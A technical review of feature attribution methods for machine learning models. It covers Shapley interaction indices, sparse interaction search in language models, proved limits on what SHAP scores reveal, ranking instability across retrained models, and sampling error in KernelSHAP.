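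The insertion result is weaker. For the product, scores of zero have a total insertion error of only 1, since every incomplete coalition has value 0. You et al. therefore use a sum of two products that share a third of the features, and again conjecture exponential growth. Each product equals 1 for $2^{d/3}$ coalitions, so the total error of zero scores is still only $2^{d/3+1}$. With 18 features that is 128, spread over 262,144 coalitions. Insertion error is therefore a poor guide to which explanations are useful, since scores that explain nothing do so well on it.

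### From self-attributing networks to ordinary scores

The definitions refer to networks with built-in contributions, but the proofs don't depend on this. The input is fixed at all ones, and $\alpha$ can be any list of $d$ numbers. The bounds therefore also apply to scores that SHAP, LIME or occlusion calculates after training, with the trained network as $f^*$ and removed features set to zero. The bounds limit how well sums of those scores can reproduce the network's outputs when features are removed.

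The theorems don't limit how accurately a network can predict. You et al. use them to explain why networks with one contribution per feature perform poorly on correlated data, but this doesn't follow. Their definition lets each contribution depend on the whole input, so a network could set every $\alpha_i$ to $f^*(x)/d$ and predict perfectly. The obstacle in the theorems comes from multiplying features together, not from statistical correlation, since the theorems assume no distribution of the data.

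Scoring groups of features instead of single features removes the error. For the product, one group that contains every feature and contributes 1 has zero deletion and insertion error. More generally, You et al. prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of features it multiplies. This can still require many groups, because a function of $d$ binary features can have up to $2^d-1$ such sets.

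### Scores for combinations

Interaction indices keep the single scores and add scores for combinations of features. For a pair, the starting point is the discrete derivative

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T),$$

which measures how much the presence of $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$ to a coalition $T$. At the empty coalition it is 1 for AND, 0 for the average and −1 for OR, so it distinguishes the three models that single scores could not.

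With more features, the derivative can differ from one coalition to the next, and an index has to summarise it. The Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

Its single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, and it adds pair scores to them. In the earlier two-feature game with values 0, 2, 1 and 6, the features get 3.5 and 2.5 and the pair gets 3, so the scores sum to 9 instead of 6, the value with both features present.

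Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define interaction scores that sum to the correct total. When the index covers single features and pairs, each feature's score is only what it adds to the empty coalition. A pair's score is its discrete derivative at the set of features that precede both members, averaged over random orderings of the features. In the two-feature game, the features then score 2 and 1, and the pair scores 3.

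*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead uses regression to find the single and pair scores that best reproduce $v$ over all coalitions. The regression uses the same weights as Kernel SHAP and must match $v$ exactly for the empty and full inputs. For the two-feature game, this also gives 2, 1 and 3.

The indices give different scores when the model contains an interaction among more features than the explanation allows. The table shows single and pair scores for a model that outputs 1 only if three features are all present.

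| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

Faith-Shap fits the coalition values best, but it gives each feature a negative individual score even though no feature ever lowers the output. The individual and pair scores can only be interpreted together.

The indices can differ on whether features help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the values described. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because someone working alone achieves nothing. It must then divide the full 5.5 units among the 55 pairs, which gives each pair +0.1.

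When the four Shapley axioms are extended to combinations of features, they no longer determine a single index, so each proposal adds a further requirement. Tsai and colleagues consider theirs the most natural, and it has the advantage that a user can check it by comparing sums of scores with $v$. But adopting it is still a choice, in addition to the choice of $v$.

### Searching for the few that matter

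The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the length of the text. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 triples, so methods that score every combination become impractical well before the text reaches the length of a typical prompt.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the full list by assuming that only a few interactions are large. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-score methods credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the double negative. It writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms, where $S$ is the set of words present:

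$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The search works roughly as follows:

1. Choose masks for which the many coefficients $F(T)$ collapse into a small number of sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. Shift the masks in a set pattern. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words belong to $T$.
3. Read the sequence of signs as a message that identifies $T$. The pattern comes from an error-correcting code, so some noise in the model's outputs does no harm.

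SPEX handles about 1,000 features and reproduced language models' outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-score methods. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. In another example, GPT-4o mini kept failing an altered trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

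The method needs around 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a fast conventional model, to the language model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the outputs. The approach relies on a hierarchy in which, if a set of features has a large coefficient, most of its subsets do too. In two tasks with 20 examples each, more than 80% of the subsets with one feature removed also had coefficients among the largest.

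Some of that hierarchy comes from the Fourier terms. A product of $k$ features has a coefficient of size $2^{-k}$ for each of the $2^k$ subsets of those features. A model that responds only to the full combination therefore looks hierarchical, even though no smaller combination has any effect. A single ten-word interaction becomes 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024, which a search for a few large coefficients could easily miss.

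Butler and colleagues report that their explanations fit 15–25% better than a sparse linear model, and that SHAP's scores did worse than always predicting the average output. The comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage because random masks keep about half the words, whereas the weights used to compute Shapley values are largest for coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of them.

ProxySPEX gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that estimates the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets. But the correction becomes unreliable for larger combinations. With $n$ features and $m$ sampled coalitions,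 the bound on its variance grows like $n^{k-1}/m$ for combinations of size $k$. For 100 features and 10,000 samples, this factor is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the assumption that large interactions are rare, reporting that most interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero. However, all these measurements depend on masking. If a model changes its answer whenever more than half of the words are missing, that reaction is an interaction among all the words, and a sparse search would have to represent it. No interaction method can distinguish such an artefact from the model's ordinary reasoning using $v$ alone.

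Even a correct list of 200 signed coefficients explains little to most people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand is slow and call for better visualisations. In practice, a heat map can probably show interactions between two words at most, and a reader who sees "never" and "fails" joined by a line still has to know that the pair score modifies the two single scores.

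### Predicting from learned groups

Sum-of-Parts gives the reader a short list of groups and makes the prediction from that list. It adds two trained components to an existing network, whose weights stay frozen:

1. A group generator examines the whole input and selects up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the patches or words.
2. The frozen network makes a prediction from each group alone, with everything else masked.
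3. A group selector gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

Both components learn from the correct labels, so nobody has to specify the groups. Owen values, by contrast, need a hierarchy before the scores can be computed. The contributions add up to the prediction exactly because the model computes the prediction by summing them.

You et al. tested the method on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and reading comprehension (MultiRC). The alternatives included methods such as SHAP and RISE, which they converted so that the network predicts from the top-scoring 20% of features.

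| Dataset and measure | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| CosmoGrid, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| MultiRC, error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

With Sum-of-Parts, errors on the two image datasets nearly tripled, a serious drawback for a model meant to be used. Masking may cause part of the increase, since the frozen network has to predict from inputs that are 80% blank. The comparison with the converted methods also overstates Sum-of-Parts' lead, because it gets up to 20 groups and they get one. With only two groups, its error on ImageNet-S was 6 percentage points higher than with five, where performance levelled off. That puts its two-group error at roughly 33%, higher than SHAP's with one group.

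Building the sum into the model doesn't explain everything either. The generator sees the whole image before it chooses the groups, so the choice itself could encode the label. You et al. tested this by training a second network to predict the label from the mask shapes alone, and on ImageNet-S it did no better than chance. A group's contribution also doesn't show how the patches inside it combine. If one group covers a dog's face and part of a lead, the user knows that the group added to the score for "beagle", but not whether the network needed the lead.

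## Proved limits on what feature scores can tell

A better baseline or a different grouping can repair many of the failures described so far. Three published results are harder to avoid, because they hold even when the removal rule is uncontroversial and the scores are exact. They concern whether scores identify the features that determine an output, whether they show how the output would respond to a change, and whether a feature ranking persists after retraining.

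### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the example of a small regression tree with two binary inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1=1,\\ -\tfrac12 & \text{if } x_1=0 \text{ and } x_2=0,\\ \tfrac32 & \text{if } x_1=0 \text{ and } x_2=1.\end{cases}$$

The output at $(1,1)$ is 1, and $x_1=1$ alone guarantees it because $x_2$ affects the output only when $x_1=0$. The features are independent because all four inputs are equally likely, so marginal and conditional removal give the same value function. The last column of the table shows a different value function, explained below.

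| Coalition | Average output | Does the coalition guarantee the output? |
|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | ¾ | 0 |
| $\{1\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\{2\}$ | 5/4 | 0 |
| $\{1,2\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, ¼) | (1, 0) |

With average outputs, feature 1 raises the value by ¼ if it enters first and lowers it by ¼ if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds ½ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is ¼. A user who reads the scores as importance would conclude that this output depends on $x_2$ and not on $x_1$, when the reverse is true.

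The criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction at $x$ if every input $z$ with $z_S=x_S$ has the same output as $x$. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. At $(1,1)$ the only minimal sufficient set is $\{1\}$, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But relevance depends on the input, and at $(0,1)$ both values are needed to guarantee the output 3/2, so both features are relevant.

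Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, had already made this criticism for classifiers with binary inputs, all equally likely. One of their classifiers outputs $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. At $(1,0,1)$ it outputs 0, and $x_3$ is irrelevant because the output depends only on $x_2$ when $x_1=1$. The Shapley values are $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$, so the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

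A single counterexample is enough to prove that exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. The inputs need not be binary, since Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous function of two real-valued inputs for which the feature that guarantees the output scores zero and the other feature gets a non-zero score.

### What the zero means

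A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the scores measure something else, which is how much each feature moved the output from its average of ¾ to 1. The two scores sum to that difference of ¼. Someone who learned only that $x_2=1$ should raise their expected output from ¾ to 5/4, so feature 2 is informative. Feature 1 scores zero because its two effects cancel, as opposite effects did in the admissions example. Its Shapley residual has a length of ¼, from which a user could tell that the zero hides an interaction.

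This reply's arithmetic is correct, but an applicant would be wrong to conclude from the zero score that the model ignores $x_1$. At $(1,1)$, changing $x_1$ raises the output to 3/2, while changing $x_2$ does not raise it.

The counterexamples do not show how often this happens in trained networks. Létoffé and colleagues still want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The evidence does not justify so broad a reassessment, but it would be sensible to reassess any conclusion that a feature is unimportant because its score is near zero.

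### Corrected SHAP scores

Their proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

For the regression tree, this gives scores of $(1,0)$, as in the last column of the table. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Effects cannot cancel, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The method also works for classes without a numerical order, such as "cat" and "dog".

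The corrected scores lose other information. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also do not reflect the size of an effect unless the user sets a tolerance $\delta$ and treats outputs that differ by at most $\delta$ as equal. An example is $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_1+0.1x_2$ with binary inputs, at $(1,1)$. If $\delta=0$, only the full input is sufficient, so each feature scores ½. If $\delta=0.1$, feature 1 is sufficient alone, and the scores become $(1,0)$. The ordinary scores, with all inputs equally likely, are $(5,\,0.05)$ and describe this model better than either corrected version.

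The same problem could be severe for deep networks with numerical outputs. If the tolerance $\delta$ is 0 and changing any one of $d$ pixels can alter the output slightly, only the complete image is sufficient, so every pixel scores $1/d$. A larger tolerance avoids this, but someone has to choose it, as with a baseline.

Checking sufficiency is also difficult because the definition covers every possible input. For one family of Boolean circuits, software can calculate ordinary Shapley values efficiently, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no efficient method can calculate Shapley values that respect relevance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The software nuSHAP therefore estimates these values by sampling and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features then counts as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample,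 which can happen because no sampled input has the same values for those features.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap between 0 and 1. The average ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0.00 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated. This doesn't fit the high overlap on iris, although agreement is easy there because the dataset has only four features. The low overlap elsewhere confirms that the choice of value function strongly affects the rankings, but it cannot show which ranking is more useful.

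### Scores that cannot reveal behaviour near the input

Users often want to know how a small change to an input would affect the output, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some widely used scores can be no better than guessing for such questions. The result covers every method that is linear and complete (meaning it satisfies the efficiency axiom), including SHAP and integrated gradients. It requires a moderately rich model class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

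A model with one feature shows why. Let $t$ be income on a scale where the applicant has $t=1$ and the baseline is $t=0$, and compare

$$f(t)=t,\qquad g(t)=3t-4\max(0,\,t-\tfrac12).$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's income, so income scores 1 in both cases. But near $t=1$, $f$ rises by one unit for each extra unit of income, while $g$ falls by one unit. A very small neural network can represent either function. The score correctly gives the total change from the baseline to the applicant's income, but it doesn't show whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the output.

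The same construction works with more features and with an average over reference data. For an additive model $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, SHAP and integrated gradients both give

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ follows the distribution of baselines. One can fix the shape of $f_j$ near $x_j$ and then change it farther away until the average produces any desired score. This requires a model class flexible enough to bend the function away from the input, and baselines that lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

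To turn this into a theorem about guessing, suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has some local property, such as an output that rises with income. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "yes" for any model with the property, and specificity is the lowest probability of answering "no" for any model without it. The construction supplies one model of each kind with identical scores. A decision rule that uses only the scores must answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. Therefore

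$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le1.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and answered "yes" with probability $p$ would achieve a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two properties can coexist, since the Shapley value has both, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates the theorem as a proof that they cannot.

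It is also a worst-case result, so users may still do better than chance on the networks that training typically produces, which may rarely bend as $g$ does. The scores can be fully informative for a restricted class of models. For example, if the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers the coefficient. The scores can also be used for the comparison they were designed for, such as checking whether the output is above its baseline value.

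*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves its result for SHAP with marginal removal and leaves conditional removal to future work. Conditional removal is unlikely to avoid the result in general. When features are independent, the two removal rules give the same scores, so the additive construction works for both.

To answer a question about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining it precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. In the income example, one run at $t=1.01$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$. Harder questions need more runs. If the output falls for 5% of nearby inputs, 100 random checks miss all of those inputs with probability $0.95^{100}\approx0.6\%$. However, each question needs its own checks, whereas people hope to use one heat map for many purposes.

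### No fixed ranking fits every retrained model

If feature scores are meant to show which features matter for a task, for example in a search for risk factors, they should stay similar when someone retrains the model. But they may change when features are collinear (strongly correlated), because one model may rely mainly on the perimeter of a cell nucleus while another, equally accurate model relies on its area.

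Caraker and colleagues study rankings based on global importance, typically the absolute SHAP value averaged over a dataset. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, it places one above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores.

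Their theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For every pair of features in a collinear group, there must be two models that score the pair in opposite orders. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof is short:

1. Choose models $f$ and $f'$ such that $f$ scores feature $j$ above feature $k$, and $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$.
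2. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher. Suppose it is $j$.
3. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$.
4. This contradicts the scores of $f'$, so the ranking is not faithful.

If the ranking places $k$ higher instead, it contradicts $f$ in the same way.

Completeness matters only if the definition of faithfulness is slightly corrected. Under the literal definition, faithfulness conflicts with stability even without completeness, because a ranking must place $j$ above $k$ to be faithful to $f$ and $k$ above $j$ to be faithful to $f'$, so a tie would be unfaithful to both. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless count ties as faithful when they discuss solutions, which makes sense if a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing a model's order. The proof still works with that weaker requirement, and the result then no longer applies if ties are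 allowed.

The theorem is close to obvious, since one list cannot agree with two lists that contradict each other. The more substantial claim is that training produces models whose lists contradict each other. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a trained network gives an equally accurate network. A training procedure that treats its inputs alike is equally likely to produce either network, so each ordering of the two features appears half the time, apart from exact ties. Real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable, so the frequency of reversals has to be measured experimentally.

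### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues verified their mathematics in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and uses 16 axioms, though the main impossibility theorem needs only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms.

Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that trained models satisfy those assumptions. One of the verified results concerns gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another. The project's axioms describe an idealised version of boosting. Under them, if two features have correlation $\rho$, the feature chosen first receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, a ratio of about 5.3 at $\rho=0.9$. In experiments with trees of four different depths, the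 models used one feature between 1.3 and 2.5 times as often as the other.

### How often rankings change

The largest test covered 77 public datasets. For each one, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair counted as unstable if the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair.

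A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so the rate rises with the number of features. It was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. The unstable pair may also be two features that hardly matter. The survey therefore shows that rankings often change somewhere, but not that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the true share of unstable datasets is probably 75–85%, because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. This estimate is not very reliable, because they give the test's statistical power as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

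Ranking reversals mainly affect features that are both correlated and similarly important. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, two features measuring perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons. Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In LendingClub data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the models ranked them in the same order.

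The same dataset provides the main evidence on neural networks. It has 30 features and therefore 435 pairs.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| XGBoost seed and test data | 162 (37%) |
| XGBoost seed only | 102 (23%) |
| Neural network (20 trained models) | 380 (87%) |
| Reference sample of 50 for one fixed network | 47 (11%) |
| Reference sample of 200 for one fixed network | 18 (4%) |

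As a control, the last two rows show how much the ranking changes when the network stays the same and only the reference data for estimating its SHAP values change. This accounts for a small part of the 87%, so most of the instability comes from differences between the trained networks. Collinearity probably does not explain all of the instability. Caraker and colleagues calculate that only about 69% of the pairs belong to the same correlated group, so some of the unstable pairs must come from different groups.

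This is one small table of medical measurements, and most of the other experiments use tree models on tables. Evidence from larger inputs is less direct. *Signal or noise?*, a study of deep networks that classify electrocardiograms, found that attribution maps from networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. This supports the broader concern about retraining but does not isolate the effect of collinear features.

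The theorem can also apply to explanations of single predictions, because its proof works for any scores that two models rank in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models for a simulated lending system with five correlated types of income. For 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for refusal depended on the model.

### Averaging over an ensemble

The proposed solution is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages importance scores over several independently trained models. In its simplest form:

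1. Train $M$ models with different random seeds.
2. Calculate the global importance of each feature in each model.
3. Average each feature's importance over the models.
4. Treat two features as tied if the difference between their averages is small relative to its variation.

The test for a tie uses

$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar\phi_j-\bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar\phi_j$ is the average importance of feature $j$ and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. A value below 1.96 means that the data do not clearly establish an order. This step matters because two averages are almost never exactly equal, even if the features are interchangeable.

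Averaging reduces the variance of the scores in proportion to $1/M$, but ranking close pairs consistently can require many models. For the perimeter and area pair, the order changed in 45% of comparisons with single models and in 30% with ensembles of 25. It never changed with ensembles of 50, probably because only 50 models were available, so every ensemble of that size drawn without repetition contains the same models. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

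Training takes a modest amount of compute for small tree models but could take a prohibitive amount for a large network. Averaging also loses the order of features within a tied group, although that order was already unreliable.

More seriously, the average no longer describes the model in use. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical sensor readings, half of the trained models use only $x_1$, and the other half use only $x_2$. The averaged scores are equal, which correctly reflects that the readings are equally useful for the task. But if the deployed model uses only $x_1$, a fault in the first sensor would ruin its predictions, while a fault in the second would have no effect. Caraker and colleagues accept this loss and, for debugging, recommend reporting the deployed model's own scores with a warning about instability.

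The distinction also limits their claim that audits for indirect discrimination are no better than a coin flip. One model is weak evidence of whether lending models trained on certain data generally rely on postcode. But if an auditor only wants to know whether that particular model relies on postcode, it doesn't matter that another training run might have produced a different one.

### Which methods each limit affects

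The Shapley value can give credit to a logically irrelevant feature because it averages over coalitions. Occlusion avoids this error because changing an irrelevant feature alone cannot change the prediction. In the regression tree with a zero baseline, occlusion gives feature 2 a score of 0 and feature 1 a score of −½. But occlusion can miss relevant features. In the OR model, it gives both features a score of zero, although either one is sufficient for the output. The corrected scores are also Shapley values, so the credit given to irrelevant features comes from combining the Shapley formula with average outputs, not from the formula alone.

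The problem with local behaviour extends to many additive scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for complete and linear methods, but occlusion also gives income a score of 1 for both $f$ and $g$, because it too compares only the applicant's input with the baseline. The derivative at the applicant's income would distinguish the two functions, though it would not show the effect of larger changes. Separately, sums of additive scores cannot reproduce strong interactions, however a method chooses the scores.

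Changing the attribution method does not remove the dependence on a particular training run. Caraker and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much the model's performance drops. On the breast cancer data, it had 396 unstable pairs, compared with 180 for SHAP in the same experiment. Whether this instability matters depends on what the user wants to explain. A bank that must justify a refusal needs the scores of the model that made the decision, while a researcher studying the causes of a disease has little reason to trust a ranking that appears in only one of 20 equally accurate models.

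## The gap between the defined score and the computed one

The proofs in the previous section assume exact scores, but software rarely computes exact Shapley values for deep networks. A 14×14 grid of image patches has $2^{196}\approx10^{59}$ coalitions. Evaluating them all at a million per second would take more than $10^{45}$ years. Chen and colleagues describe fast exact algorithms for linear models and decision trees, but for most neural networks the software has to estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. The estimates can therefore be wrong even if the value function is the one the user wanted.

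### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the features in that order, running the model after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change in output when it enters.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

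Sampling 100 orders of 196 patches takes about 19,500 model runs. The changes in $v$ along any order add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The estimates therefore have the correct sum even after a single order, so a correct sum is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

The standard error of a score estimated from $m$ sampled orders is $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many model runs. If a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, $\sigma$ is zero and one order is enough, so the sampling error comes from interactions between features.

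Sampling noise can easily swap two features with similar scores. Let

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=2,\quad v(\{2\})=1.8,\quad v(\{1,2\})=6.$$

An example with two features keeps the arithmetic short, although sampling is unnecessary at that size. The contributions are $(2,4)$ if feature 1 enters first and $(4.2,1.8)$ if feature 2 does, so the exact scores are the averages, $(3.1,2.9)$. If a share $p$ of the sampled orders start with feature 1, the estimates are $4.2-2.2p$ and $1.8+2.2p$, which wrongly rank feature 2 higher whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.545. This happens 38% of the time with 10 sampled orders, 18% with 100 and 0.2% with 1,000.

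Running each order together with its reverse removes the error in this example. For any two features, each enters before the other in exactly one of the two orders, so the average splits their interaction equally, as the Shapley value does. Interactions among three or more features still cause noise.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once by fitting an additive model to sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the procedure:

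1. Run the model on the empty input and the full input.
2. Draw a coalition size $s$ from 1 to $d-1$ with probability proportional to $1/\big(s(d-s)\big)$, then draw a random coalition of that size.
3. Run the model on that coalition, and repeat until there are $n$ coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_n$.
4. Find the scores $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S_k}\beta_i-v(S_k)\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^d\beta_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

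The sampling probabilities in step 2 correspond to a weight for each coalition of

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four features, a coalition of one or three has weight ¼ and a coalition of two has weight ⅛. A regression on all the coalitions with these weights gives the exact Shapley values.

With these weights and 196 patches, about a quarter of the sampled coalitions keep ten patches or fewer. If a network labels nearly blank images "maze", a larger sample measures that response more precisely but does not remove it from the scores.

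Covert and Lee prove that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for a modified version of KernelSHAP that is easier to analyse. Their measurements suggest that the original has negligible bias and even lower variance. Covert and Lee also recommend pairing each coalition with its complement, which cancels noise from pairwise interactions just as reversed orders do. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps KernelSHAP, and in one of its examples 256 coalitions already give very accurate estimates on average.

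Worst-case guarantees require far more runs. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, analyse a related estimator for value functions with $|v(S)|\le C$. To keep the Euclidean length of the error vector below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at most

$$\frac{4dDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

runs, where $D$ is less than $\pi^2$ for Shapley values. For a probability, 196 patches, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is about 2.5 million runs. Even then, an error of 0.1 spread evenly over the patches is about 0.007 per patch, while the average score cannot exceed $1/196\approx0.005$. Most networks should be easier than the worst case, but the calculation shows how small patch scores are compared with the noise.

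KernelSHAP can produce useless scores when it runs the model too few times. Stiller and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts the one-dimensional Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The scores had a median correlation of 0.946 with a reference estimate with 256 regions and 1,024 runs. The median correlation was only 0.050 when they used 1,024 regions and 2,048 runs, since two coalitions per region barely determine the regression coefficients.

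LeverageSHAP uses the same regression but samples the coalition sizes differently and reweights the samples to compensate, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a sample size of order $d\log^2d$ is enough for LeverageSHAP's error to follow the simple $1/n$ pattern, compared with $d\log^4d$ for KernelSHAP. These are sufficient sizes, so either method may reach that pattern with fewer samples.

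### Testing a ranking

DASH tests whether two features are tied across retrained models, and a similar test can compare features $i$ and $j$ under sampling noise in a single model. Covert and Lee show how to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the scores from the sampled coalitions, which gives

$$Z=\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\hat\Sigma_{ii}+\hat\Sigma_{jj}-2\hat\Sigma_{ij}}}.$$

As before, an absolute value below 1.96 leaves the order unsettled at the usual 5% level.

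The covariance matters because the scores must add up to a fixed total, so overestimating one score means underestimating at least one other. In the two-feature example with 100 random orders, each score has a standard error of 0.11 and the two errors are exact opposites. The difference between the scores therefore has a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than the true gap of 0.2. Treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.16 for the difference. With 1,000 orders, the correct figure falls to 0.07, well below the gap.

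If the software doesn't report a covariance matrix, a user can repeat the estimate with, say, 20 random seeds and calculate the standard deviation of the difference directly.

An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches. If all the patches had equal scores, about 950 pairs would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. It is better to test only the few comparisons that a conclusion depends on, or to use a stricter threshold.

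### Trained explainers

KernelSHAP starts from scratch for every input. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, the explainer, to output all the scores in one pass. Each training step draws an input $x$ and a coalition $S$, computes $v(S)$ with the original network, and adjusts the explainer $\Phi$ to reduce

$$\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

The coalitions follow KernelSHAP's weights, so a perfect explainer would solve KernelSHAP's full regression for every input and thus output exact Shapley values. Training does not require exact Shapley values as examples.

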